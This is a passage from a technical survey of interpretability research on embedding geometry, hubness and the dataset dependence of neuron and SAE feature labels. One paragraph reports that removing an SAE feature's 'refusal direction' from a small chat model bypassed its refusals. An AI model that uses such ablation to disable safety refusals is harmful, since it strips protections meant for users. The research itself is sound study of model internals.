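In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three early language models. The average similarity between random words was clearly positive in almost every layer. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in the lower and middle layers and close to 1 in the last. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted this baseline before interpreting other similarities.

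Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to individual dimensions. They wrote cosine similarity as a sum with one term per dimension:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Averaged over random pairs, the terms add up to the anisotropy, so each dimension's share of it can be measured. The researchers computed these shares for 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimensions with the largest shares, recomputed the similarities, and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained.

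| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained after removing 1 dimension | After removing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |

Each of the first four models has 768 dimensions. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, a few dimensions do not dominate the similarities. A dimension can raise the average similarity without much changing which pairs are most similar. GPT-2's largest dimension supplied most of the average similarity, but removing it left the pattern of similarities mostly intact because it added roughly the same amount to every pair. Removing the next two largest dimensions as well changed the pattern drastically.

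The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. A neighbor list for an opening word would therefore consist mostly of other opening words.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set each dimension to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. In BERT's final layer, the gap between dimensions' influence on similarity and their influence on predictions was smaller. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that in the last layer of many newer models, dimensions with extreme values on most inputs raise the probability of common tokens. The other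 dimensions can together outweigh them when a rarer token fits. A dimension can therefore distort comparisons of meaning and still contribute to the output.

Word frequency also distorts similarities. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) collected BERT's vectors for the same word in ten sentences and found the smallest sphere that held them all. Common words had larger spheres. Zhou and colleagues then used cosine similarity to predict how people rated the similarity of word pairs on a scale from 0 to 10. The predictions tended to be too low for words with large spheres and too high for words with small ones. For example, people rated "eliminate" and "out" 4.4, but the prediction was 0.8. They rated "alcohol" and "chemistry" 3.6, and the prediction was 5.8.

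The size of the spheres correlated with these errors at 0.24 to 0.42, and word frequency at only 0.10 to 0.20, so the effect is modest, but it can mislead systematically. Names of African countries had smaller spheres than names of North American ones, and BERT's vectors distinguished less between countries in Africa than between countries in North America and Europe. An analyst might read such a neighborhood as the model's view of Africa, when it partly reflects how often the names appeared in the training text.

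Crowding is often milder among close neighbors than across the whole space. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, divided representations into 20 clusters and subtracted each cluster's average from the representations in it. On a measure where 1 means the representations are spread perfectly evenly in all directions, BERT's score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 and RoBERTa's from almost 0 to 0.60, while GPT-2's stayed near 0.

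Within a neighborhood, other properties can still outweigh meaning. Rajaee and Pilehvar compared uses of the same verb in sentences with labelled word senses. In BERT, two uses with the same tense but different meanings were on average 14.2 units apart, while two with the same meaning but different tenses were 14.9 apart. Uses with the same tense were also closer in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The differences are small, but in a list of a verb's neighbors, uses with the same tense would tend to rank above uses with the same meaning.

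### When another measure beats cosine similarity

These studies covered a few older models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 text encoders, which are models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. Nine were language models not specifically trained to do this, such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To get one vector from these, Parupudi averaged the token vectors or took the last one. The other ten were trained further to give similar sentences similar vectors.

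Parupudi scored sentence pairs from seven datasets with 19 similarity measures, including cosine, and compared each measure's ranking of the pairs with the ranking from the dataset's labels. Each comparison gives a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

An encoder counted as crowded if its largest dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. In a space of 768 dimensions, an even split would give each dimension about 0.13%. On the ten well-spread encoders, the best alternative to cosine similarity improved rank correlation by an average of 0.001, which was not statistically significant. On the nine crowded encoders, the best alternative gained 0.055 over cosine similarity's average of 0.324.

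The successful alternatives limit how much one dimension can contribute. The best one compares the ranks of the entries within each vector instead of their values. It gained 0.053 on its own, so the advantage did not come from choosing the best measure after seeing the results. Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute differences between entries without squaring them, gained 0.028.

Across the 19 encoders, the gain tended to be larger when the largest dimension held more of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The usual measure of anisotropy, the average similarity between random sentences, can be misleading. It was higher in E5-large (0.70) than in Qwen2.5-7B (0.57), yet E5-large counted as well spread, with only 0.2% of the variance in its largest dimension. In Qwen2.5-7B the largest dimension held 15%, and the best alternative gained 0.067.

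Parupudi also tested other explanations. Model size did not explain the result, because SFR-Embedding-Mistral is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B and gained only 0.004. Scaling all vectors to length 1 made almost no difference. Training mattered mostly through its effect on geometry. E5-Mistral was trained specifically for cosine similarity, but its vectors remained crowded and it gained from the alternatives. Multilingual BERT had no such training, but its vectors were well spread and it did not gain from them.

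To test whether the dominant directions were responsible, Parupudi removed the ten highest-variance directions from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, cosine similarity's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over it shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions caused the problem, although removing them also removes anything else they encode. They explain only part of the crowded encoders' weakness, since removing them closed about a third of the gap to the well-spread encoders, where cosine similarity's average score was 0.602.

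The evidence is indirect for neighborhood explanations. Parupudi compared vectors for whole sentences, mostly short and in English, and did not test neurons or SAE decoder directions. Only three of the seven datasets contain graded human ratings of similarity. The other four record whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether one implies the other. Rank correlation also covers all pairs, not just the closest few that make up a neighbor list. The result matters most to analysts who compare raw representations from ordinary language models, because most of the crowded encoders were ordinary language models.

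### Hubs

Even in a well-spread space, a few items can appear in very many neighbor lists. Researchers call these items hubs and the problem hubness. If every item has a list of its ten nearest neighbors, each item appears in ten lists on average, but a hub may appear in hundreds while many items appear in none.

Some items appear on many nearest-neighbor lists mainly because, in a space with many dimensions, the distances from one item to all the others tend to be almost equal. An item slightly closer to the center of the data is then slightly closer to nearly everything, and that small difference is enough to put it on many lists.

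Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted an item as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbors of at least 100 others. Among 50,000 short text excerpts, with neighbors ranked in the same order as cosine similarity would give, they found between 25 and 237 hubs, depending on the model and the texts. In the paper's examples, hubs appeared near excerpts with quite different meanings, but hubs filled at most about 7% of the places in the neighbor lists.

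Neighbor counts were more uneven in the models' vocabularies. In OPT, one token was among the ten nearest neighbors of 17,868 others, more than a third of the vocabulary. OPT's main hubs (tokens that appear in unusually many neighbor lists) included a padding marker and a filler entry called "madeupword0000". OLMo had only two hubs, and neither appeared in more than 153 lists, so the problem varies greatly between models.

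Some hubs are meaningful because they reflect how common a word is. When a model predicts the next token, it compares the text so far with every token in its vocabulary, and words such as "the" and "and" very often rank near the top. On one collection of texts, the Pythia model's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not.

Training an encoder for similarity does not prevent hubness. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found it in all-mpnet-base and all-MiniLM-L12, two encoders from families that Parupudi classed as well spread. Hubness was high on a collection of newsgroup posts but low on news articles and Yahoo Answers questions, so the same encoder can be reliable on one collection and not on another. Hubness also affects image encoders. In *GICDM* (2026), even in the least affected combination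 of image encoder and dataset, 10% of the images appeared in no list of five nearest neighbors.

A hub on a neighbor list reveals little about the concept, and in a concept graph it would look like a central idea. A simple way to check for hubs is to count how many other lists contain the same item. These studies measured texts, tokens and images, so how often SAE features act as hubs is still unknown.

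### Repairs and what they discard

Anisotropy is not necessarily a fault in the model. The model families that best transferred skills between languages in Holmström and colleagues' study were also among the most anisotropic. Corrections for anisotropy change how an analyst compares representations, and each can remove real information along with the distortion.

**Centering** subtracts the average representation from every vector. This removes the component that all items share, but a dimension that varies a lot still dominates the similarities. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centering brought similarities closer to human ratings of word pairs in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

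Centering can also hide the problem. After Rajaee and Pilehvar centered clusters of GPT-2's representations, the points lay along a line, on both sides of zero. Positive and negative similarities then cancel, so the average for random pairs is near 0 even though one direction determines nearly every similarity. *IsoScore* (2021) likewise argues that average cosine similarity does not measure how evenly representations use a space.

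**Standardizing** also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary equally. It was the most successful of the four repairs that Timkey and van Schijndel compared on 4,577 word pairs. After standardizing, the final layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, whereas earlier work had found the final layers much worse. Standardizing also cancels the arbitrary rescaling of dimensions that Steck and colleagues described. But it makes a dimension with tiny, meaningless variations count as much as one the model uses heavily.

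**Whitening**, the step behind the causal inner product, makes the variance equal in every direction, which can weaken real clusters. If concepts form two clusters, the gap between them adds a lot of variance, and whitening shrinks that gap relative to the differences within each cluster. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that perfectly even spaces are not always compatible with clusters.

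**Removing the top directions** means deleting those with the most variance. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that this raised the rank correlation with one set of human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.47 to 0.66 for BERT and from 0.25 to 0.56 for GPT-2. Removing directions separately within each cluster raised GPT-2 further, to 0.62. The deleted directions carried information about verb tense and sentence structure, so an analyst studying a past-tense feature could delete the information it responds to. On Parupudi's well-spread encoders, removing ten directions lowered the average for cosine similarity by 0.014.

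Keeping only the directions with the most variance, as many two-dimensional maps do, can be worse. In some layers of Qwen3-8B, two directions held 98% of the variance. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language of the text. In these layers, classifiers using only those two directions did no better than chance, while classifiers using all the other directions were right 96% to 99% of the time. On a map of the top two directions, the model would appear not to distinguish languages.

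**Rank-based measures** need no average or variance from a collection of texts, so the choice of texts can't affect them. They keep the order of the entries but discard their sizes. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averages 180 while the others mostly stay within 1 or 2 of zero, yet in a ranking that dimension counts only as the largest. Ranks also depend on the individual dimensions, so rotating all the representations can change the rank-based neighbors even though it leaves cosine similarities unchanged.

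A different repair, **mutual proximity**, addresses hubs. It replaces the distance between two items with an estimate of how likely each is to be the other's nearest neighbor, so an item that is moderately close to everything no longer ranks highly everywhere. Nielsen and Hansen combined it with a step that gives every dimension the same bell-shaped distribution and every vector a length of 1. On the newsgroup posts, this reduced hubness by 69% to 83% in four widely available encoders, and a classifier that labelled each post by its neighbors made 7% to 9% fewer errors. The repair helped little or not at all where hubness was already low. It may also hide real structure, because a general concept such as "animal" could reasonably be close to hundreds of specific concepts that are each closer to something else.

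## The same unit on different text collections: how top-activating examples change

An analyst can only find examples that are in the dataset being searched, and a better measure of similarity doesn't add any. A unit's top-activating examples all come from one probing dataset. If another dataset gives different examples, the unit's label changes even though the network is the same.

### One neuron, three labels

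Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT's final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the top examples began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Among sentences from online novels, the top examples described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. An analyst who saw only one of these lists would have had little reason to doubt a label based on it.

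To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer vector for the marker that opens every input, which is often used to represent the whole sentence. Each of the vector's 768 entries is one neuron's activation. They also scored the sentences on random directions in the same space.

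Annotators then read sets of ten sentences and looked for any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Two people judged each set.

| Ten sentences | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
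| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Randomly drawn | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The sample was small, and its 25 "neurons" appear to be 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons, since the counts for the separate collections add up to 25.

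A coherent list of top-activating examples shows that sorting by the unit groups similar sentences, because randomly drawn sets rarely looked coherent. But neurons and random directions produced patterns at nearly the same rate, so a pattern gives no reason to think that the network uses that particular direction for anything. The 2013 experiment with handwritten digits suggested the same, and in the BERT study, annotators counted the patterns without knowing which sets were random.

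This comparison covers only neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. SAE features might do better than random directions in the same test, but anyone who uses coherent examples as evidence for a feature would need to show this.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each collection covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences. A linear classifier could distinguish the four collections with high accuracy using only the sentence vectors, so the collections occupy largely separate regions of BERT's space. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore differ from one collection to another.

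The strength of the top activations also differed between collections. For every neuron and every pair of collections, the researchers compared the ranges of the neuron's top ten activations, which overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. If an analyst merged two such collections, the new top ten would all come from one of them, and the analyst wouldn't see how the other collection's top examples differed.

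Narrow collections explain why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. For that, the paper distinguishes three ways in which a network might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one collection occupies.
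- A **local concept** has no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, but no direction leads steadily toward more of them.

Local concepts can make almost any direction look meaningful. The sentences farthest along a direction are often close to each other, so they tend to share a topic. The annotators would then be describing the cluster that happens to lie there.

To test this, the researchers compared two sets of dot products for each list. One set compared the top-activating sentences with each other, and the other compared them with their ten nearest neighbors in the full space. If a list is simply a piece of a cluster, histograms of the two sets should look alike. The locality score measures their overlap, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the heights of bar $i$ in each histogram:

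$$\text{locality} = \frac{\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)}{\sum_i \max(p_i, q_i)}$$

Scores range from 0 for histograms with no overlap to 1 for identical histograms. The average was 0.026 for lists in which annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for lists in which they did not. The difference was statistically significant overall ($p = 0.0004$), but not in either of the two Wikipedia collections alone. Since even the lists with a pattern scored close to 0, the scores support the claim that clustering contributes to the patterns, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that the patterns arise mainly from local clusters.

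A few unusual sentences also appeared in many neurons' top-ten lists. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lay farthest from the others on average, about 1,640 sentences, filled 48% of the 7,680 places in these lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. These sentences resemble the hubs in nearest-neighbor lists, except that hubs tend to lie near the center of the data and these lie at its edge. They do not fully explain the changing patterns, which persisted when the researchers left out the farthest 1% or even 10% of sentences.

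The last cause is differences between annotators, who ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns found per direction. For 38% of the randomly drawn sets, one annotator saw a pattern and the other did not.

### Some directions do hold across collections

The same paper has evidence that some of BERT's directions are global. The researchers split each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 tokens occurred in each group. In each collection, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs.

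Across all four collections, 1.9% of pairs changed steadily, while random orders would agree in this way for only about one pair in 13 million. So some neurons track the same tokens in all four collections. The tokens that most often changed steadily were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are", whereas the annotators had mostly written down topics. Only about 7% of the relationships that appeared in one collection held in all four, and a steady change may still be small.

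A global direction can be hard to see in a top-ten list. For example, if a neuron combines ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one about each, and an annotator would see no pattern.

### Probing datasets for images and SAE features

BERT is an old model, and a single vector per sentence is a crude unit of analysis. Similar effects have appeared in other networks, though not always for the same reasons.

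Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used NetDissect to label 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network. NetDissect labels each neuron with the concept that best matches where it is active in a set of annotated images. They ran it on two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron could respond to both concepts, but the label from one dataset usually scored below the method's cutoff on the other. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the datasets contain. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and a method that chooses from annotated objects can't return one that is missing or very rare.

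Explanations based on nearest vectors can also depend on the dataset. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a classifier on each of two datasets to separate images with the concept from images without it, and used the classifier's direction as the concept's vector. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. They were almost perpendicular, so they would probably have quite different neighbors. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probing dataset similar to the network's training data.

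In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept SAE features fixed and changed the text used to label them. They automatically labeled about 250 features in each of two language models, using samples from four collections: the Pile (a large mix of public text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. They then scored the labels in four ways, including how well a second language model could predict a feature's activations from its label.

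A feature whose label scored well on one text collection did not reliably score well on the others. The researchers measured this consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all differences in score come from lasting differences between features. They treated values below 0.5 as poor. Across the four collections, the values ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. This instability was not visible in the average scores. On the smaller model, for example, the average for one common test stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four collections.

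However, the researchers got equally poor results when they drew new random examples from the same collection, with values from −0.08 to 0.35. Much of the apparent disagreement between collections may therefore be sampling noise. Features may also differ between collections for good reasons, since one that responds to legal language has little to respond to in computer code. That explanation is weaker for the Pile and C4, which are both general text but also agreed poorly. The ten best-scoring features on each overlapped slightly less than expected by chance, but the expected overlap was less than one feature, so that comparison is weak evidence by itself.

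The labels themselves may be more stable than these scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels from different conditions stayed highly similar in meaning. But one of their two measures was cosine similarity from a small encoder in the E5 family, and Parupudi found that even random pairs of sentences have an average similarity of 0.70 in E5-large. High cosine similarity between two labels may therefore be weak evidence that they have similar meanings.

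Changing the language is a stricter test, because the meaning can stay the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert between them without changing a word. Karne looked at which SAE features of Google's Gemma 3 27B were active at the end of each sentence. The active features of an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, so some features seem to follow meaning across languages.

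The labels were less general than this suggests. Karne chose features that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and had labels about content. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording, and an analyst could not tell this from the labels. The features also missed Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as Latin Serbian. The factor of four is an upper limit because the selection favored features that respond to the English sentences. The selection did not favor either Serbian alphabet, so this bias does not affect the 1.35 figure.

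Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found what looks like a dataset-level concept in SAE features. They searched Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the text provided. The best features from one set of reading questions were right about 80% of the time on new questions of the same kind. Some also worked on equations with missing values, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. The SAE at an earlier layer had good features for several of the other datasets, but the search on reading questions had not picked them. Labelling the selected features "answerable question" would therefore have overstated what they detect. Ordinary linear classifiers also transferred unevenly, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs.

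### The text that trains an SAE

With an SAE, the choice of text matters both when the SAE is trained and when analysts later search a collection for examples. The training collection influences which features the SAE has.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The SAEs differed only in their training data, which was the Pile for one and chat conversations for the other. The researchers wanted to know which SAE could explain the model's refusals. They already had a "refusal direction", the average difference between representations of harmful and harmless instructions.

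A single feature from the chat SAE approximated this direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE combined. Its top examples were the ends of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest Pile feature was broader and often fired on words such as "bomb". Removing the chat feature's direction from the model also bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the Pile feature's direction.

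Their explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so an SAE with about 33,000 features gains little from devoting a feature to them. The text mattered more than the model: an SAE trained on chat text with the base model, which had no chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model. The experiment used one small model and one SAE per dataset, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

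Results from medical text are similar. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a general-purpose set of SAEs for the same models. The medical SAEs accounted for 15% to 20% more of the variance. Their published examples include features for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the Gemma Scope examples include features for the words "often" and "get". Labels for both kinds of feature scored above 0.9 out of 1 for how well they predicted activation. A high label score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has features for the concepts an analyst cares about.

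*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares SAEs for GPT-2 by counting how many features in one have a close match in another, judged by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. About 55% of features matched in the largest dictionaries when only the random starting values differed, but only 6% to 29% matched when the training text differed. The lowest figure came from comparing simple children's stories with general text, and the highest from comparing two broad collections, the Pile and RedPajama. The percentages depend on the cutoff for a close match, so the gap between them is more informative than their exact values.

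Other evidence favors broad text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs become unstable when their training text is unlike anything the model has learned. They trained pairs of SAEs from different starting values and counted the features that both SAEs in each pair found. For Pythia 2.8B, the pairs shared 29% of features when trained on text the model had written, and 13% to 22% when trained on collections of instructions, which this model had not been trained to follow. But in five other models, the Pile gave slightly more shared features than the model's own text. Cho and colleagues conclude that web collections are varied enough to cover what these models have learned. Their test measures whether training repeatedly on one collection gives the same features, but it doesn't show that two broad collections would give the same ones.

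### Can broad text and simpler neurons avoid the illusion?

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study may avoid the problem found in BERT. They examined neurons that help predict one particular token, such as "go", and asked which attention heads activate those neurons. They expected such neurons to behave consistently in any context. They also drew their examples from the Pile, which combines many sources, including books, code and academic writing.

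The researchers' stronger argument is how they chose the neurons. They selected each one because its output weights had an unusually large dot product with the vector for one token. This evidence comes from the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on which text an analyst searches. But it applies to few neurons. In GPT-2 Large, they selected the top 40 in each of the last five layers, fewer than 1% of the neurons in those layers. It also explains only how a neuron affects the output, and the inputs that activate the neuron may still vary between collections.

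The argument from broad text also has some support. In each of the 50 sets of top examples that the researchers counted, the prompts came from at least two of the Pile's sources, and from about four on average. A mixed list can still be misleading if most of its examples come from one source or if sources with weaker activations never reach the top. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations occur only in one kind of text. Labelling each neuron separately on each source would have been a more direct test. The poor agreement between the Pile and C4 also suggests that breadth alone doesn't make label scores stable.

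### Statistical guarantees for a label

Researchers can calculate how much a label might owe to the luck of the sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as a search through a fixed list of concepts for the one most similar to the neuron. If the measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept are both present or both absent, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every concept's measured accuracy is within

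$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $|C|$ is the number of concepts on the list. With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.023. The chosen concept could seem better than it is by that much, and the best one could seem worse by the same amount, so the choice costs at most 0.046 in accuracy.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare concepts. Accuracy is a poor measure for them, because if a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a neuron that never fires still matches the concept on 99.9% of them. Sensitivity is more informative, but its $n$ counts only the images that contain the concept. In the same example, $n$ would be ten and $r$ would be 0.73, which rules out almost nothing.

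Yan and colleagues also measured stability by resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing repeats, labelled the neuron on each, and counted how often it received each label. Across three image networks and two labelling methods, the most common label appeared in between 28% and 91% of runs on average, depending on the network and method. They suggest reporting a set of likely labels instead of a single one. Sets that covered 90% of the runs contained between 1.3 and 7 concepts on average.

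They give a formula for the probability that such a set contains the right concept, provided that the concept is on the list and clearly beats the others. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, but all of them reuse the same images. If the original dataset is unrepresentative, all the runs can be wrong together, so the true probability may be lower than the formula gives.

The guarantees also assume that the probing dataset is a random sample of the inputs that matter. Resampling the Quora questions would probably have kept producing song titles for neuron 221, with no sign of the dates or the briefcases. Resampling estimates how much a label would vary within one collection, so checking whether the label holds elsewhere requires another collection.

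### What a check on several collections can detect

Checking a unit on several collections can catch a label that is too narrow, as it did with neuron 221. This works best if the analyst searches each collection separately, since merging them can hide disagreement. The analyst also needs repeated samples from each collection, because van der Ben and colleagues found that new samples alone could change the scores as much as a new collection. Random directions provide another baseline. If their labels agree across collections as often as those of the real units, the agreement is only weak evidence about the units.

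When the labels differ, the check doesn't show why. Neuron 221 might respond to three separate concepts, to one broader property, or to no concept a person would recognize. For example, all nine sentences the paper quotes for it contain proper names. Names could be the shared property, or their presence could be a coincidence, since they are common in songs, history and fiction. To find out, someone would have to write sentences with and without names and see which ones activate the neuron.

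Labels that agree across collections may all be wrong in the same way. Comparing four English collections can't reveal that a feature misses the same content in Serbian. Lists of top examples also leave out weak activations and cases the feature misses, no matter how many collections are used. Consistent lists may reflect regularities in language that would appear even with a randomly initialized network. The check also can't reveal a concept for which the SAE has no feature. An analyst using the Pile SAE for Qwen would have found a general feature for harm on every collection, but no sign that a cleaner feature for refusals was possible.

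## Tests on new inputs: do labels from top-activating examples hold up?

A label written from top-activating examples implies predictions about how the feature responds to other inputs. If a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, texts that activate it weakly should also be about the bridge, and new texts about the bridge should activate it. Searching more collections for top examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with BERT, tests neither prediction. Other researchers have tested them, mostly on SAE features.

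### Weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature

This feature's strongest activations in Claude 3 Sonnet are almost all references to the bridge. To check the rest of the range, Templeton and colleagues drew about 1,000 of its activations from the SAE's training data. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted each one:

| Rating | How the label relates to the text |
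|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole text |
| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to a part away from the activating words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating words, or related to words near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating words |

Texts that activated the feature strongly all fit the label closely. Texts about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions also activated it, but more weakly. The researchers had picked this feature as one of four that were easy to label, so a typical feature's label would probably fit less well.

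A critic interpreted the same plot, which shows the ratings at each level of activation, differently. Strong activations are rare, and most texts that activate the feature do so only weakly. The critic concluded that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the label is irrelevant to the median text on which the feature is active.

The two readings are compatible, because specificity can rise steeply with activation, as it did for the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues measured. The disagreement is about which activations should count. One reply to the critic was that strong activations matter more to the model's output, since deleting them harms its predictions more than deleting weak ones. On this view, specificity should weight each text by its activation:

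$$\text{weighted specificity} = \frac{\text{total activation on texts with the concept}}{\text{total activation on all texts}}$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on each of 40 texts about the bridge and an activation of 1 on each of 60 other texts. Its ordinary specificity, the share of active texts that are about the bridge, is 40%. Its weighted specificity, the share of total activation that falls on those texts, is 400/460, or 87%.

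Despite this reply, weak activations still matter, because deleting them somewhat harms the model's predictions. They also matter to anyone who uses the feature as a detector. In the example, an alarm that sounded at any activation would be wrong 60% of the time, while an alarm set at half the maximum would always be right. Anthropic's well-known demonstration, in which the feature made Claude write about the bridge, set the feature to ten times its highest observed activation, so it doesn't show what weak activations do.

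Other features have the same problem. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Gemma 2 features by hand and found that the top examples often looked clean, but lower activations, more than 98% of the total, looked different and much noisier.

### New texts that should activate a feature

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the opposite error, in which a feature doesn't activate on texts that fit. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it, ten from its top activations and five sampled from the rest with a preference for stronger activations. They then had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it.

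The prompt contained no label, so a bad label could not lower the result. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. A published label's sensitivity may therefore be lower than the figures below.

The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that had enough examples and still fired on at least 90% of their own shortened excerpts. Most of these features had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

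Ten texts give only a rough estimate. A feature that fires on 70% of suitable texts would score 50% or less about 15% of the time by chance, so some of the 82 may be better than they appear. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23, because a feature with that 70% rate would score 20% or less only about once in 600 tries.

The new texts might also have failed because they didn't resemble the examples. To check this, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing whether each text had activated it. They rated only one of the failed texts "unrelated" to the examples and 79% "indistinguishable" from them, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature. So most of the texts that failed were ones a person would expect to activate the feature.

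Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Among smaller SAEs, sensitivity also fell with size in all seven designs that the researchers tested. One known cause of missed texts is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. For example, a "math" feature may not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead. An analyst who reads only the top examples of the "math" feature would not notice that it misses algebra.

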